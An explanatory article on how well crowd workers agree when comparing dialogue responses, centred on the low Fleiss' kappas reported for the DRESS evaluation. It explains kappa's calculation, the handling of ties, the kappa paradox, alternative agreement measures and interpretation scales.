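# Agreement between crowd workers who compare dialogue responses

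## How crowd workers compare two dialogue responses

In a pairwise comparison, a person reads part of a conversation and two possible replies, then picks the better reply or declares a tie. Researchers use these comparisons to rank dialogue models, which are programs that write the next turn of a conversation. The judges are mostly crowd workers, people who do short paid tasks through crowdsourcing websites. Han, Kim and Chang (2022), in *Measuring and Improving Semantic Diversity of Dialogue Generation*, ran such a test on one of these websites, Amazon Mechanical Turk. Workers preferred the paper's new model to each of six rivals on both questions they were asked, but their agreement with one another was barely above chance. It is hard to know whether this low agreement undermines the preference for the new model.

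The new model was meant to address an old complaint that dialogue models often produced replies such as "I don't know", which fit almost any conversation and add nothing to it. Han and colleagues sorted the responses in DailyDialog, a collection of about 13,000 everyday English conversations, into 20 groups by meaning. Almost half of the responses fell into the five largest groups, which also held more of the dull ones. Their training method, DRESS (short for "Diversifying Responses Semantically"), therefore gives each training response the weight (1 − p)^30, where p is the share of responses in its group. A response from a group with 10% of the data gets a weight of about 0.04, and one from a group with 2% gets about 0.55. The method also penalises the model for producing responses from the largest groups. This training could yield replies that are varied but irrelevant. Han and colleagues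 considered automatic measures sometimes untrustworthy, so they also had people judge the responses.

### What the worker sees

The context is the conversation so far, and a response is the turn that a model adds to it. An item is a context with two responses to it. A criterion is the quality that a question is about, and a judgment is one worker's answer for one item and one criterion.

*Understanding and Improving the Exemplar-based Generation for Open-domain Conversation* (Han, Kim and colleagues, 2021) reproduces the screen that workers saw, and the 2022 test followed nearly the same protocol. The screen begins with a definition of each criterion, followed by a short conversation. In the sample, a user mentions that the Montessori method of schooling helped their daughter, the bot replies that it has read the history of Maria Montessori, and the user asks whether there was anything interesting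 in it. Response A is a garbled line about history being the bot's favourite subject, and Response B falsely describes Montessori as an American history teacher. For each criterion, the worker clicks "A wins", "It ties" or "B wins". The order of the two models is random, so a habit of clicking the first option favours neither.

Neither reply in the sample is any good, and a careful worker could defend all three answers.

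Appropriateness is how well a response fits the conversation so far. The 2021 screen asked which response was more "fluent, logical, and appropriate to its given context". Informativeness is how much meaningful, relevant content a response carries. In *Distilling the Knowledge of Large-scale Generative Models into Retrieval Models*, Kim, Seo and colleagues (2021) explained both criteria in more detail to workers who scored single responses from 0 to 2. They told the workers to lower the appropriateness score if a response seemed illogical, out of context or confusing, and the informativeness score if it was "bland and generic".

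Suppose someone writes, "I adopted a dog from the shelter last week, and he hides under the bed whenever I come home." One model answers, "Poor thing. I hope he gets used to you soon." The other answers, "Shelter dogs often need weeks to settle, and a quiet corner with a blanket helps. What is your favourite film?" The first reply fits the message but contains almost no information. The second gives the owner useful advice, then changes the subject. A worker could reasonably choose the first for appropriateness and the second for informativeness.

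Researchers do not agree on what "appropriateness" and "informativeness" mean. Finch and Choi (2020), in *Towards Unified Dialogue System Evaluation*, compared 20 papers and found 21 differently worded criteria, 11 of which appeared in only one paper. They treat appropriateness as relevance, or staying on topic, and merge informativeness with specificity and diversity. Liang and Li (2021), in *Towards Standard Criteria for human evaluation of Chatbots*, read 105 papers and counted more than 27 criteria. They define appropriateness as an overall impression of the response, and advise against using it because they find it too vague for workers to judge. They define informativeness as the amount of new information in the response.

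Such differences in definition can change which reply a worker prefers. Under one definition in Finch and Choi's collection, a reply is more informative if it has "unique words and multi-topic clauses", so the question about films counts in favour of the second reply to the dog owner. Under the wording Han and colleagues used in 2021, the question does not count, because it has no bearing on the context. Workers in two studies that both report agreement on "informativeness" may therefore have judged different things.

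### Choices in the format

In the 2022 test, workers read a conversation they took no part in and judge one new turn. Finch and Choi call this kind of test static. Sixteen of the 20 papers in their survey used static tests, and only two had the judges talk to the model themselves. A static test cannot show whether a model repeats or contradicts itself over several turns.

Smith, Hsu and colleagues (2022), in *Human Evaluation of Conversations is an Open Problem*, tried pairwise comparison during a live chat, among other methods. Each worker chatted with a bot and, after every message, chose between two replies and wrote a reason for the choice. The chosen reply became the bot's turn, and the conversation continued from there. These workers had no tie option, and the question about interest began with "If you had to say". A tie option spares workers from guessing when two replies seem equally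 good, but it also adds a third answer on which they can differ.

The usual alternative to comparison is a rating scale, but workers use scales differently. Kulikov and Miller (2018), in *Importance of Search and Evaluation Strategies in Neural Dialogue Modeling*, had people chat with a model and score the whole conversation from 1 to 4. Some people were so much harsher than others that three who scored the same system had clearly separate averages. In a pairwise comparison, a harsh worker is harsh on both replies, so the harshness cancels out. Smith and colleagues add that, according to psychology, people tell two things apart more reliably than they place one thing on an absolute scale. Comparison does not remove every personal habit, however, since some workers declare ties more readily than others.

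The models in these studies are now outdated, but the method is still used daily. On the website Arena, people chat with current AI models, compare them and vote. Constantin (2026), in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses*, reported that every major lab uses the resulting leaderboard and that Arena's paid evaluation service had reached $100 million in annualised revenue. *AI大模型周榜* (2026), published by IT之家, summarises the ranking for the week of 16 to 22 November 2026, which is based on anonymous blind votes. IT之家 cautions that the ranking reflects users' subjective preferences and is not an absolute test of ability.

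### The comparison of DRESS with six baselines

All seven systems in the human evaluation of 2022 started from the same small dialogue model, Blender-90M, which has 90 million parameters. They differed in how the authors trained them on DailyDialog:

- Vanilla is the model with ordinary training.
- MMI favours responses that depend strongly on the context.
- CVAE adds a hidden random variable, so that one context can lead to many responses.
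- EDF deletes training pairs that teach the model to give the same reply to many contexts, or many replies to the same one.
- NT penalises generic responses during training.
- AdaLabel softens the training targets to make the model less overconfident.

Han and colleagues used 50 items for each of the six pairings and had three workers judge every item, which gives 150 judgments per criterion in each pairing, or 1,800 in all. They did not ask workers about diversity, the quality DRESS was meant to improve, because nobody can tell from a single reply whether a model's replies are varied.

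Sixty-four workers took part. They needed no expertise in linguistics, but they had to be in Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom or the United States. They also needed more than 1,000 approved tasks on the platform and an approval rate above 95%. The authors paid them $0.25 a task and put the time for a task at 84 seconds, which makes about $10.70 an hour.

They also limited each worker to 20 annotations. An annotation was most plausibly a completed screen with both questions, since 64 workers giving 20 single judgments each could have supplied only 1,280 of the 1,800. On that reading, the workers completed 900 screens, an average of 14 each, and were paid about $225 in total.

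The results, in per cent of judgments, were these:

| DRESS against | Appropriateness: wins | Losses | Ties | Informativeness: wins | Losses | Ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vanilla | 35.3 | 24.7 | 40.0 | 36.0 | 28.0 | 36.0 |
| MMI | 40.0 | 34.7 | 25.3 | 40.7 | 36.0 | 23.3 |
| CVAE | 44.7 | 30.0 | 25.3 | 36.7 | 36.0 | 27.3 |
| EDF | 35.3 | 24.7 | 40.0 | 32.7 | 23.3 | 44.0 |
| NT | 28.0 | 25.3 | 46.7 | 37.3 | 26.0 | 36.7 |
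| AdaLabel | 28.7 | 24.0 | 47.3 | 32.7 | 31.3 | 36.0 |

DRESS has more wins than losses in every row and on both criteria, but the margins vary. Converted back into counts, the result against CVAE is 67 wins to 45 losses on appropriateness but only 55 to 54 on informativeness. Across all six pairings, DRESS won 35% of the judgments and lost 27% on appropriateness, and won 36% and lost 30% on informativeness. The rest, a third or more, were ties. Han and colleagues concede that they had too few judgments to get a statistically significant result in every pairing.

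The size of a lead also depends on whether ties are counted. A win rate is the share of judgments that favour one system over the other. DRESS's win rate against Vanilla on appropriateness is 35% if ties stay in the total and 59% (53 of 90) if they are left out. The team's 2021 study left ties out of its win rates. Both figures are correct, but a reader who sees only the second may think the workers were much more decided than they were.

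To measure how much the workers agreed, the authors calculated Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 when people agree only as often as expected by chance and 1 when they always agree. Kappa was 0.09 for appropriateness and 0.04 for informativeness.

### The authors' explanation of the low agreement

Han and colleagues report the two kappas in an appendix and account for them in a few sentences. Set out as an argument, their reasoning has three explicit steps and an implied conclusion:

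1. Fleiss' kappa is low for both criteria.
2. Crowd workers differ greatly in culture and training, so agreement among them can be low, especially when the task is subjective, as this one is.
3. The cap on annotations per worker, which the authors set in order to reduce bias, may have made the group of workers more diverse.
4. The preference for DRESS therefore stands.

The authors never write down the fourth step. But in the main text they conclude from the table that DRESS has better conversational abilities than the baselines, and they don't withdraw or weaken that conclusion in the appendix.

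For the second step they cite two works. The study by Kulikov and Miller, with its generous and harsh judges, concerns scores for whole conversations. *Cross-replication Reliability* (Wong, Paritosh and Aroyo, 2021) uses judgments of facial expressions in videos and refers to crowd workers with "high cultural and training variances", a phrase that the appendix repeats. These works make it believable that crowd workers would disagree about dialogue responses too, but they cannot establish that culture and training caused the disagreement among these 64 people.

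The numbers could also be low because some workers clicked without reading, because the two responses were often about equally good, or because the questions were too vague, as Liang and Li would expect of questions about appropriateness.

If the workers read carefully and have different tastes, 53 wins against 37 losses records how taste divides in that group, and a developer can reasonably act on it. If many of them clicked at random, the same count mixes a few real preferences with a lot of noise, and another 50 items might reverse it. The explanation in the appendix assumes something close to the first case. The following sections test its steps one by one, beginning with what a kappa of 0.09 measures.

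## What Fleiss' kappa measures

If three workers pick at random among "A wins", "B wins" and "tie", some of them will still agree. When all three answers are equally popular, any two workers match on one item in three by luck alone, so an agreement of 40% is less impressive than it sounds. Fleiss' kappa, which the biostatistician Joseph Fleiss introduced in 1971, corrects for this luck:

κ = (Po − Pe) / (1 − Pe)

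Po is observed agreement, the share of pairs of judgments on the same item that are identical. Pe is chance agreement, the share that would be identical if judgments did not depend on the item. The numerator is the observed agreement above chance, and the denominator is the maximum possible agreement above chance.

### The calculation on ten items

*Measuring agreement among several raters classifying subjects* (Moons and Vandervieren, 2025) derives both quantities from pairs of raters (people who judge or classify things). If x of the r workers on an item choose A, they form x(x − 1)/2 matching pairs. The same formula gives the number of matching pairs for B and for ties. The agreement on that item is the total number of matching pairs divided by the number of all pairs, r(r − 1)/2. Po is the average agreement over all items.

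With three workers there are three pairs. All three match if the workers are unanimous, one matches if two workers agree against the third, and none match if all the answers differ. Here are ten invented items:

| Item | A wins | B wins | Tie | Matching pairs (of 3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
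| 6 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 7 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| 8 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| 9 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 10 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 12 | 8 | 10 | 11 of 30 |

Observed agreement is 11/30, or 0.367.

Chance agreement comes from the totals alone. Of the 30 judgments, 40% are for A, 26.7% for B and 33.3% are ties. Two workers who answer in these proportions without looking at the item both choose A with probability 0.4 × 0.4, and the same goes for the other answers. Pe is therefore 0.160 + 0.071 + 0.111 = 0.342, and

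κ = (0.367 − 0.342) / (1 − 0.342) = 0.04.

Kappa is this low because workers who answered at random in these proportions would produce almost as much agreement. On average, they would be unanimous on 1.2 of the ten items, compared with two in the example, and would give three different answers on 2.1 items, compared with three in the example. A single answer can also change the result noticeably. If the worker who called item 4 a tie had chosen A instead, kappa would be 0.08.

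Kappa is 1 when all workers agree on every item, provided that they use more than one answer across the items. It is negative when workers agree less often than expected by chance. With three workers, it cannot fall below −0.5, which it reaches when every item gets one vote for A, one for B and one for a tie.

### The two kappas of the DRESS evaluation

Han and colleagues published their kappas without the observed agreement, but it can be reconstructed from their results. The reconstructed figures below assume that Han and colleagues pooled all six comparisons, which the paper does not state. Pooling gives 300 items for each criterion, with three pairs of judgments per item.

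| | Appropriateness | Informativeness |
|---|---|---|
| DRESS wins, loses, ties | 35.3%, 27.2%, 37.4% | 36.0%, 30.1%, 33.9% |
| Chance agreement | 33.9% | 33.5% |
| Reported kappa | 0.09 | 0.04 |
| Observed agreement | 39.9% | 36.2% |
| Matching pairs out of 900 | about 359 | about 326 |
| Matching pairs expected by chance | about 305 | about 302 |

Two workers who judged the same pair of responses for informativeness agreed about 36 times in 100. They would have agreed between 33 and 34 times by chance alone.

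A small positive kappa may also be due to chance. *Large-Sample Variance of Fleiss Generalized Kappa* (Gwet, 2020) gives the formula for kappa's standard error under purely random judging, meaning its typical distance from zero. For 300 items, three workers and these shares of answers, the standard error is about 0.024. The kappa for appropriateness is 3.8 standard errors above zero, which random judging would almost never produce. The kappa for informativeness is 1.7 standard errors above zero, below the usual threshold of 1.96. The workers' answers about appropriateness therefore depended at least partly on the responses, but the evidence is too weak to tell whether their answers about informativeness did. Both calculations treat the 300 items as independent, so they overstate the evidence if the six comparisons reused the same 50 conversations.

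This standard error is useful only for testing whether kappa is zero. Gwet complains that researchers and software packages have long also used it to calculate confidence intervals for kappa. In a simulation with a true kappa of 0.56, seven raters and 50 items, the resulting 95% intervals contained the true value only 56% of the time. Calculating a sound interval for the DRESS results would require the individual judgments for each item.

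If each reported kappa is the average of six separate kappas, one per comparison, observed agreement would be slightly higher, at about 41% and 37%. Pooling the comparisons can also raise kappa, because ties are more common in some comparisons than in others. Workers declared ties on appropriateness in 47% of judgments when DRESS was compared with AdaLabel, but in 25% when it was compared with MMI. Two workers on the same item always judge the same two models, so they share that tendency even if they cannot tell one item from another within the comparison. Such differences alone could produce a pooled kappa of up to 0.02 for appropriateness and 0.01 for informativeness.

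### Kappa as variation between items

Judgments can vary because the items differ or because workers disagree about the same item. Fleiss' kappa is the share of the total variation that comes from differences between items.

The derivation starts with a single answer, such as A. Each judgment is scored 1 if it is A and 0 otherwise. For a given item, q is the share of all available workers who would choose A, and p is the average of q over the items.

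1. The total variance of the scores is p(1 − p).
2. Two workers drawn at random for one item both choose A with probability q².
3. Averaged over items, q² equals p² plus the variance of q, because the average of a square exceeds the square of the average by exactly the variance.
4. Chance agreement on A is p². Observed agreement on A therefore exceeds it by the variance of q, which is the variation between items.

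The same holds for B and for ties. Summed over the three answers, the variance between items is Po − Pe and the total variance is 1 − Pe. Kappa is the first divided by the second.

*Beyond kappa* (Banerjee, Capozzoli and colleagues, 1999) gives this ratio for two raters and yes-or-no answers. It notes that the ratio matches the result of a one-way analysis of variance in which each item is a group. This analysis is the standard method for splitting variation into a part between groups and a part within them.

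In the DRESS evaluation, a kappa of 0.09 means that 9% of the variation in judgments of appropriateness came from differences between items. If the spread was similar for all three answers, the share of workers who would choose a given answer varied from item to item with a standard deviation of about 14 percentage points. For example, 21% of workers might choose DRESS on one item and 49% on another. For informativeness, the standard deviation was about 9 points.

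The remaining 91% of the variation arose among workers who had read the same conversation and the same two replies. It includes differences of taste, careless clicking, different readings of the question, and worker bias, which is a worker's stable tendency to answer in one way whatever the item. Kappa cannot separate these causes, so kappa alone does not support the paper's explanation of its value.

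The same distinction appears in forestry. *Rating experiments in forestry* (Pommerening, Pallarés Ramos and colleagues, 2018) analysed 36 experiments in which groups of 9 to 20 people, nearly all of them forestry staff, marked trees for felling. Some people marked many trees and others few, and some trees attracted marks from almost everyone. The paper concludes that Fleiss' kappa mostly reflects the second pattern, how strongly individual trees attract marks.

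Kappa therefore depends on the choice of items as well as on the workers. Suppose workers split evenly on every item, which gives a kappa of 0. If a researcher replaces half the items with ones where B is gibberish and 95% of workers prefer A, kappa rises to 0.25, although the workers are no more careful.

### Preference without agreement, and agreement without preference

Suppose that on every item, 60% of the available workers would choose A and 40% would choose B. Two workers judging the same item agree with probability 0.36 + 0.16 = 0.52. Two workers judging different items agree equally often, because every item has the same split. Observed agreement therefore equals chance agreement, and kappa is 0. Yet the workers as a group prefer A, and a large enough study would detect this preference.

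(The 60% here describes everyone who might take part. If five workers judged each item and every panel split exactly three to two, kappa would be −0.25, since random panels would sometimes be unanimous.)

Now suppose that workers unanimously prefer A on half of the items and B on the other half. A and B tie overall, but observed agreement is 1, chance agreement is 0.5, and kappa is 1.

A win rate depends on the average of the judgments over all items, while kappa depends on how far the items differ from that average, so either can be high while the other is low. DRESS can therefore have 35% wins and 27% losses even with a kappa near zero, though that does not make the gap reliable.

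Workers can also agree perfectly without reading the responses. If they all always click the option on the left, and A appears on the left in half of the items, they all choose A in that half and B in the rest, so kappa is again 1. Kappa measures reliability, the degree to which judgments depend on the item rather than on who judged it. A high kappa therefore does not show that the judgments are valid, meaning that they capture the intended quality, here appropriateness or informativeness.

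### How ties affect kappa

If all answers are equally popular, adding a tie option lowers chance agreement from 50% to 33%. But Fleiss' kappa ignores any order among the answers, so "A wins" against "tie" counts as the same level of disagreement as "A wins" against "B wins".

Fleiss' kappa can be low even when no worker prefers the worse reply. For example, workers might all agree on which reply is better, with A better in half of the items and B in the other half, but each declare a tie at random 40% of the time. Two workers then both declare a tie with probability 0.16 and both choose the better reply with probability 0.36, so observed agreement is 0.52. The shares of A, B and tie votes are 30%, 30% and 40%, so chance agreement is 0.34 and kappa is only 0.27.

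In another group, everyone agrees that the same 40% of items are ties, and on the other items each worker picks the better reply by tossing a coin. Observed agreement is 0.4 + 0.3 = 0.7, chance agreement is still 0.34, and kappa is 0.55. This is twice the first group's kappa, although these workers agree about which reply is better only by chance.

A kappa over three answers combines agreement about which items are ties with agreement about which side is better otherwise. If the workers who compared DRESS with its rivals declared ties regardless of the item, the kappas of 0.09 for appropriateness and 0.04 for informativeness would correspond to about 0.3 and 0.12 among the judgments where workers picked a winner. If they mostly agreed about ties, their agreement on the winner could be close to zero. The published totals fit both possibilities. Separate kappas for tie or no tie and for the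 winner would have shown which was the case.

### The kappa paradox

When nearly all judgments are the same, kappa can be close to zero even though workers almost always agree, which statisticians call the kappa paradox. Suppose a good model faces a broken one and wins 95% of all judgments, with no ties. Two workers who answered at random in these proportions would agree 90.5% of the time. If the real workers agree 91% of the time, kappa is 0.05.

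*How Usable Are Geospatial Foundation Models?* (2026), an evaluation of 89 AI models for geographic data, reports a kappa of 0.00 for two of the attributes that its raters scored. The two raters agreed on 13 of 14 models for one attribute and on all 14 for the other. The formula gives the first value if one rater scored every model the same and the other gave a different score once. The second value must be a convention, because when raters agree on everything, kappa is 1, or zero divided by zero if they used only one score.

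Researchers disagree about whether this is a defect of kappa. In an earlier version of their article, *Measuring agreement among several raters classifying subjects* (2023), Moons and Vandervieren contrast two published views. Gwet objected in 2012 that kappa calculates chance agreement from all the judgments, as if workers had made every one of them at random. Kraemer and colleagues had written in 2002 that high reliability is hard to show with any measure when the things to be judged hardly differ. Their point follows from the derivation above, because if A is better on every item, there is little variation between items for the judgments to reflect. In a pairwise comparison, the more completely one model beats another, the harder it therefore becomes to get a high kappa.

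The kappas of the DRESS evaluation are low because observed agreement was low, not because of the paradox. The shares of wins, losses and ties were each close to a third, so chance agreement was within a percentage point of its minimum of 33.3%.

### Systems or screen positions

A researcher can record a judgment as "DRESS wins" or as "the left-hand response wins". This choice affects kappa, which depends on the overall share of each answer.

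If all workers see an item's responses in the same order, switching between coding by system and coding by position only renames the answers within that item, so observed agreement stays the same, but chance agreement changes. With the sides assigned at random, a model that wins 95% of judgments is on the left about half of the time, so left and right each receive about 50% of judgments. If workers choose the better model 95% of the time on every item, they agree 90.5% of the time, which gives a kappa of 0 with coding by system and 0.81 with coding by position. Coding by position removes the paradox, but kappa then no longer measures whether workers distinguish between items, because a preference for the same model on every item now counts as agreement beyond chance.

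Kappa for appropriateness in the DRESS evaluation differs only slightly between the two codings because neither system won by much. If the reported 0.09 comes from coding votes by system, coding them by position would give about 0.095.

Coding answers by position is riskier if the order of the responses changes from worker to worker. Three workers who all prefer DRESS may then click left, right and left, and coding by position would count their unanimous preference as disagreement. But if the researcher codes by system, reshuffling for each worker keeps a shared habit of clicking left from producing matching answers. Han and colleagues shuffled the order, but they do not say whether the three workers on an item saw the same order, or whether they coded answers by position or by system.

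### Other measures of agreement

Several other coefficients serve similar purposes. They differ mainly in what they count as chance, and they give different values for the same ten items:

| Measure | What it compares agreement with | Ten items | With many workers who each judge a few items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percent agreement | Nothing | 0.37 | Useful beside a corrected measure |
| Cohen's kappa | Chance, from the habits of two fixed raters | Does not apply | Unsuitable |
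| Fleiss' kappa | Chance, from all judgments together | 0.04 | Suitable if every item has equally many judgments |
| Krippendorff's alpha | The same, with a correction for small samples | 0.07 | Suitable, even with missing judgments |
| Gwet's AC1 | A baseline that falls as answers become more unequal | 0.06 | Usable, but zero does not mean random judging |
| Intraclass correlation (one-way) | Variation among workers on the same item | 0.07 | Suitable, especially for numerical scores |

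Percent agreement is the easiest to understand, but it rises when there are fewer answers to choose from or when one answer dominates.

Cohen's kappa, from 1960, has the same formula as Fleiss' kappa but calculates chance agreement from how often each rater chooses each option. Suppose that one worker chooses A 70% of the time and another 30% of the time, both at random. They will agree on 42% of items. Chance agreement is also 42% under Cohen's method, so Cohen's kappa is 0. Fleiss' method pools the workers' choices, which gives a chance agreement of 50% and a kappa of −0.16. Fleiss' kappa thus counts worker bias as disagreement. Gwet explains that with only two raters, Fleiss' kappa reduces to Scott's pi, a coefficient from 1955, and not to Cohen's kappa, despite its name.

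Cohen's kappa needs the same two people to judge every item, so it can't be used for the DRESS evaluation, which had 64 workers. Fleiss' kappa lets different workers judge different items. According to *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies*, it assumes that the raters are a random selection from a larger population and that every item gets the same number of judgments. The DRESS evaluation had three judgments for every item, but its workers were not a random selection because they chose their own tasks on a website.

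Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement instead of agreement. Menzner and Leidner (2026), in *Multi-Label Agreement*, show that on complete data it differs from Fleiss-type coefficients only in how it treats a finite sample. The chance calculation for alpha always pairs two different judgments, whereas the one for Fleiss' kappa can pair a judgment with itself. With 30 judgments, a kappa of 0.04 becomes an alpha of 0.07. With 900, a kappa of 0.09 becomes an alpha of 0.091.

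Fleiss' kappa and Krippendorff's alpha differ more clearly when judgments are missing. *Measuring inter-rater reliability for nominal data* (Zapf, Castell and colleagues, 2016) tested both on simulated data with judgments deleted at random. Fleiss' kappa has to drop every item with a missing judgment, and it was off by more than 20% when half of the judgments were missing. Alpha uses every item that still has at least two judgments, and its average error stayed below 1%. Alpha is therefore the better choice when some workers skip items, or when a researcher sets ties aside, leaving items with unequal numbers of judgments.

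Gwet proposed AC1 to avoid the kappa paradox. It also has the form (Po − Pe) / (1 − Pe), but with a different Pe. *Labeling Free-text Data using Language Model Ensembles* (2025) gives this Pe as the sum of p(1 − p) over all answers, divided by the number of answers minus one, where p is each answer's share. In the two-answer case, the reasoning is that raters guess on some items and are certain on others, and that very unequal shares are a sign of little guessing.

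Vach and Gerke (2023), in *Gwet's AC1 is not a substitute for Cohen's kappa*, object that when there are two possible answers, this baseline equals the disagreement expected by chance. They describe two raters who each answer "yes" 90% of the time and agree on 80% of cases, the lowest agreement possible with those shares. Cohen's kappa is −0.11, and AC1 is 0.76. In simulations by Menzner and Leidner, raters who ignored the items and said "yes" 20% of the time had an average AC1 of 0.53, while the Fleiss-type coefficient stayed at about zero. A high AC1 can therefore come from workers who never look at the responses. The choice of coefficient hardly matters for the DRESS evaluation because the answers were so evenly spread. AC1 would be about 0.10 for appropriateness and 0.04 for informativeness.

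The intraclass correlation, the counterpart of Fleiss' kappa for numerical scores, is the share of variation that lies between items. Its advantage is that it can treat a tie as halfway between a win and a loss. Scoring the ten items with 1 for A, 0 for a tie and −1 for B lowers the correlation from 0.07 to 0.01, because much of the agreement in the example was about ties. A more elaborate version can also estimate each worker's habits, but only if the same workers judge overlapping sets of items. With 64 workers averaging about 14 screens each, those estimates would be rough.

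Zapf and colleagues recommend the bootstrap for estimating the margin of error of both Fleiss' kappa and alpha. The researcher draws items from the study at random, with replacement, until the sample has as many items as the original, then recalculates the coefficient. After about a thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the results form the 95% confidence interval. Menzner and Leidner add that the resampling must reflect the structure of the study. When one worker judges several items, that worker's habits affect all of those judgments, so a bootstrap that treats every item as independent can make the interval too narrow.

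## How to read a kappa value

Researchers usually interpret kappa with one of two scales. Landis and Koch (1977), in *The Measurement of Observer Agreement for Categorical Data*, gave names such as "slight" and "moderate" to ranges of kappa. The teaching page *Assessing agreement using Cohen's kappa* gives a version of this scale that Altman adapted in 1991. The second scale comes from a 1980 textbook on content analysis, the systematic coding of texts and other media, by Klaus Krippendorff, who devised the alpha coefficient. He recommended discarding data with agreement below 0.67 and treating data with agreement between 0.67 and 0.8 as tentative.

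| Kappa | Landis and Koch | Altman | Krippendorff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0 | Poor | – | Discard |
| 0 to 0.20 | Slight | Poor | Discard |
| 0.21 to 0.40 | Fair | Fair | Discard |
| 0.41 to 0.60 | Moderate | Moderate | Discard |
| 0.61 to 0.80 | Substantial | Good | Discard below 0.67, otherwise tentative |
| 0.81 to 1 | Almost perfect | Very good | Good |

The DRESS evaluation's kappas of 0.09 for appropriateness and 0.04 for informativeness are therefore "slight" or "poor", and Krippendorff's rule calls for discarding the data. Although the two kappas share a label, only the one for appropriateness is clearly above zero.

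### Where the scales came from

Landis and Koch drew up their labels for a single example. Two neurologists, one in Winnipeg and one in New Orleans, had read the same patient records and sorted the patients into four classes, from certain multiple sclerosis to doubtful or none. They chose the same class for 64 of the 149 Winnipeg patients and 33 of the 69 New Orleans patients, which gives Cohen's kappas of 0.21 and 0.30, both labelled "fair". Landis and Koch called their divisions "clearly arbitrary", offered them as benchmarks for discussing this example, and gave no reason for setting the boundaries at multiples of 0.2.

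Krippendorff's cut-offs suit work in which people label texts and later users treat each label as a fact. In *Agreement is overrated*, Amidei, Piwek and Willis (2019) report that his scale became the standard in computational linguistics after a 1996 article by Jean Carletta. They also name Krippendorff himself among those who consider the choice of scale arbitrary and task-dependent.

The two scales also conflict. A kappa of 0.65 is "substantial" agreement on one scale but low enough to discard the data on the other. Researchers still use both, sometimes together. For example, *LAMUS* (2026), a collection of labelled legal arguments, describes its kappa of 0.85 as "almost perfect" and also compares it with a threshold of 0.67.

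Other authors tie the threshold to the use of the data. According to *The Quick Red Fox gets the best Data Driven Classroom Interviews* (2025), a manual for education researchers, recommended minimums run from 0.4 to 0.8. The manual favours the high end where definitions leave no room for judgment and mistakes could do serious harm. It considers lower values more acceptable where the truth is uncertain, or where researchers average over so much data that individual errors wash out. (Wong, Paritosh and Aroyo would drop fixed thresholds and compare kappa with the result of repeating the study.)

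Averaging can change the verdict completely. In *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences* (2026), a study of how people and AI models judge answers, annotators graded answers from 0 to 4. Krippendorff's alpha for a single grade was 0.571, which fails his test, but the average grade of a panel had a reliability of 0.802. The Spearman–Brown formula describes this gain. If one judgment has reliability ρ, the average of k judgments has reliability

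kρ / (1 + (k − 1)ρ).

Using the DRESS kappas as ρ gives the average of three workers a reliability of about 0.23 for appropriateness and 0.11 for informativeness. Reaching 0.8 would take about 40 workers per item for appropriateness and 96 for informativeness. Three votes are therefore weak evidence of which reply most workers would prefer in a particular conversation. A win rate, however, is an average over all 50 items in a comparison, and neither scale covers such averages.

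### What evaluations of generated text report

Amidei and colleagues examined 135 papers from 2008 to 2018 in which people evaluated computer-generated text. Only 24 reported any measure of agreement, and 16 of those appeared from 2016 to 2018. Fleiss' kappa averaged 0.53 in the five papers that used it and ranged from 0.29 to 0.78. Krippendorff's alpha averaged 0.62 in another five, and Cohen's kappa averaged 0.40 in four. The lowest value was a weighted kappa of 0.07. By Krippendorff's rule, researchers should have discarded most of these evaluations.

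Both DRESS kappas are far below the lowest Fleiss' kappa in the survey. But five papers are a weak basis for a norm, and the survey found that nine of the 24 papers used a coefficient that did not suit their data, such as Fleiss' kappa for numerical scores. Almost none stated how many items the calculation covered.

The 111 papers that report no agreement figure are a bigger problem. Researchers can easily leave the figure out, as Han and colleagues could have done with their two kappas, and they have more reason to do so when agreement is low. The published average is therefore probably too high, though nobody can tell by how much.

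Reporting has improved since then, but unevenly. *Who Annotates in NLP?* (Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) used an AI model to extract the details of 2,667 annotation tasks from 1,603 language-processing papers published between 2018 and 2025. The papers often omitted agreement values, especially when the task was to evaluate a model. *Illusions of the Gold Standard* (Mei, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 284 recent papers on longer generated texts and found that hardly any reported statistical confidence or calculated in advance how many judgments the study needed.

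These two audits also show that 0.67 is a demanding cut-off. Their annotators were academics and students who looked up facts in papers, such as how many people had judged the texts. In the audit by Kunilovskaya and colleagues, the alpha between human annotators was 0.585. Mei and colleagues compared three trained annotators' answers to yes-or-no questions with the lead authors' answers and got a Cohen's kappa of 0.51, with 81% raw agreement. Both values are below 0.67 even though the questions were factual, so crowd workers can hardly be expected to reach that cut-off when they judge matters of taste.

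A kappa can be calculated only if at least two annotators judged the same items. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) compares collections of human preferences that developers use to train chatbots. Two of them, HH-RLHF and PRISM, together contain about 196,000 comparisons but have only one annotator per prompt. The paper's own collection has 2,582 prompts with at least ten annotators each.

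### Agreement in studies from 2025 and 2026

Three recent studies used the same answer options as the DRESS evaluation (A, B or a tie). *FACES* (2026) compares AI systems that give emotional support. *Enhancing User Engagement in Socially-Driven Dialogue through Interactive LLM Alignments* (2025) checks data for training AI systems to give emotional support and to persuade people to donate to charity. *TaP* (2025) checks preference data in Chinese.

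Other studies did not offer a tie option. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), experts chose the better of two research reports, and in *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences*, annotators chose the better of two answers. In *AttuneBench*, Lubrano, Sayed and colleagues (2026) asked people to predict which of two replies a chatbot user had preferred. In *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) used six grades, from "much better" for one response to "much better" for the other.

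The last three rows of the table don't come from comparisons between two responses. In *How Stylistic Similarity Shapes Preferences in Dialogue Dataset* (2025), outside annotators rated whole dialogues. For *HumanAgencyBench* (2025), workers from the crowdsourcing website Prolific rated how well AI assistants support people's control over their own lives. For *MSI-Bench* (2026), Prolific workers checked voice assistants' responses against specific requirements.

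| Study | Answer options | Who judged | Coefficient | Raw agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Han and colleagues (DRESS) | A, B, tie | 64 crowd workers, 3 per item | Fleiss' kappa 0.09 and 0.04 | About 40% and 36% (reconstructed) |
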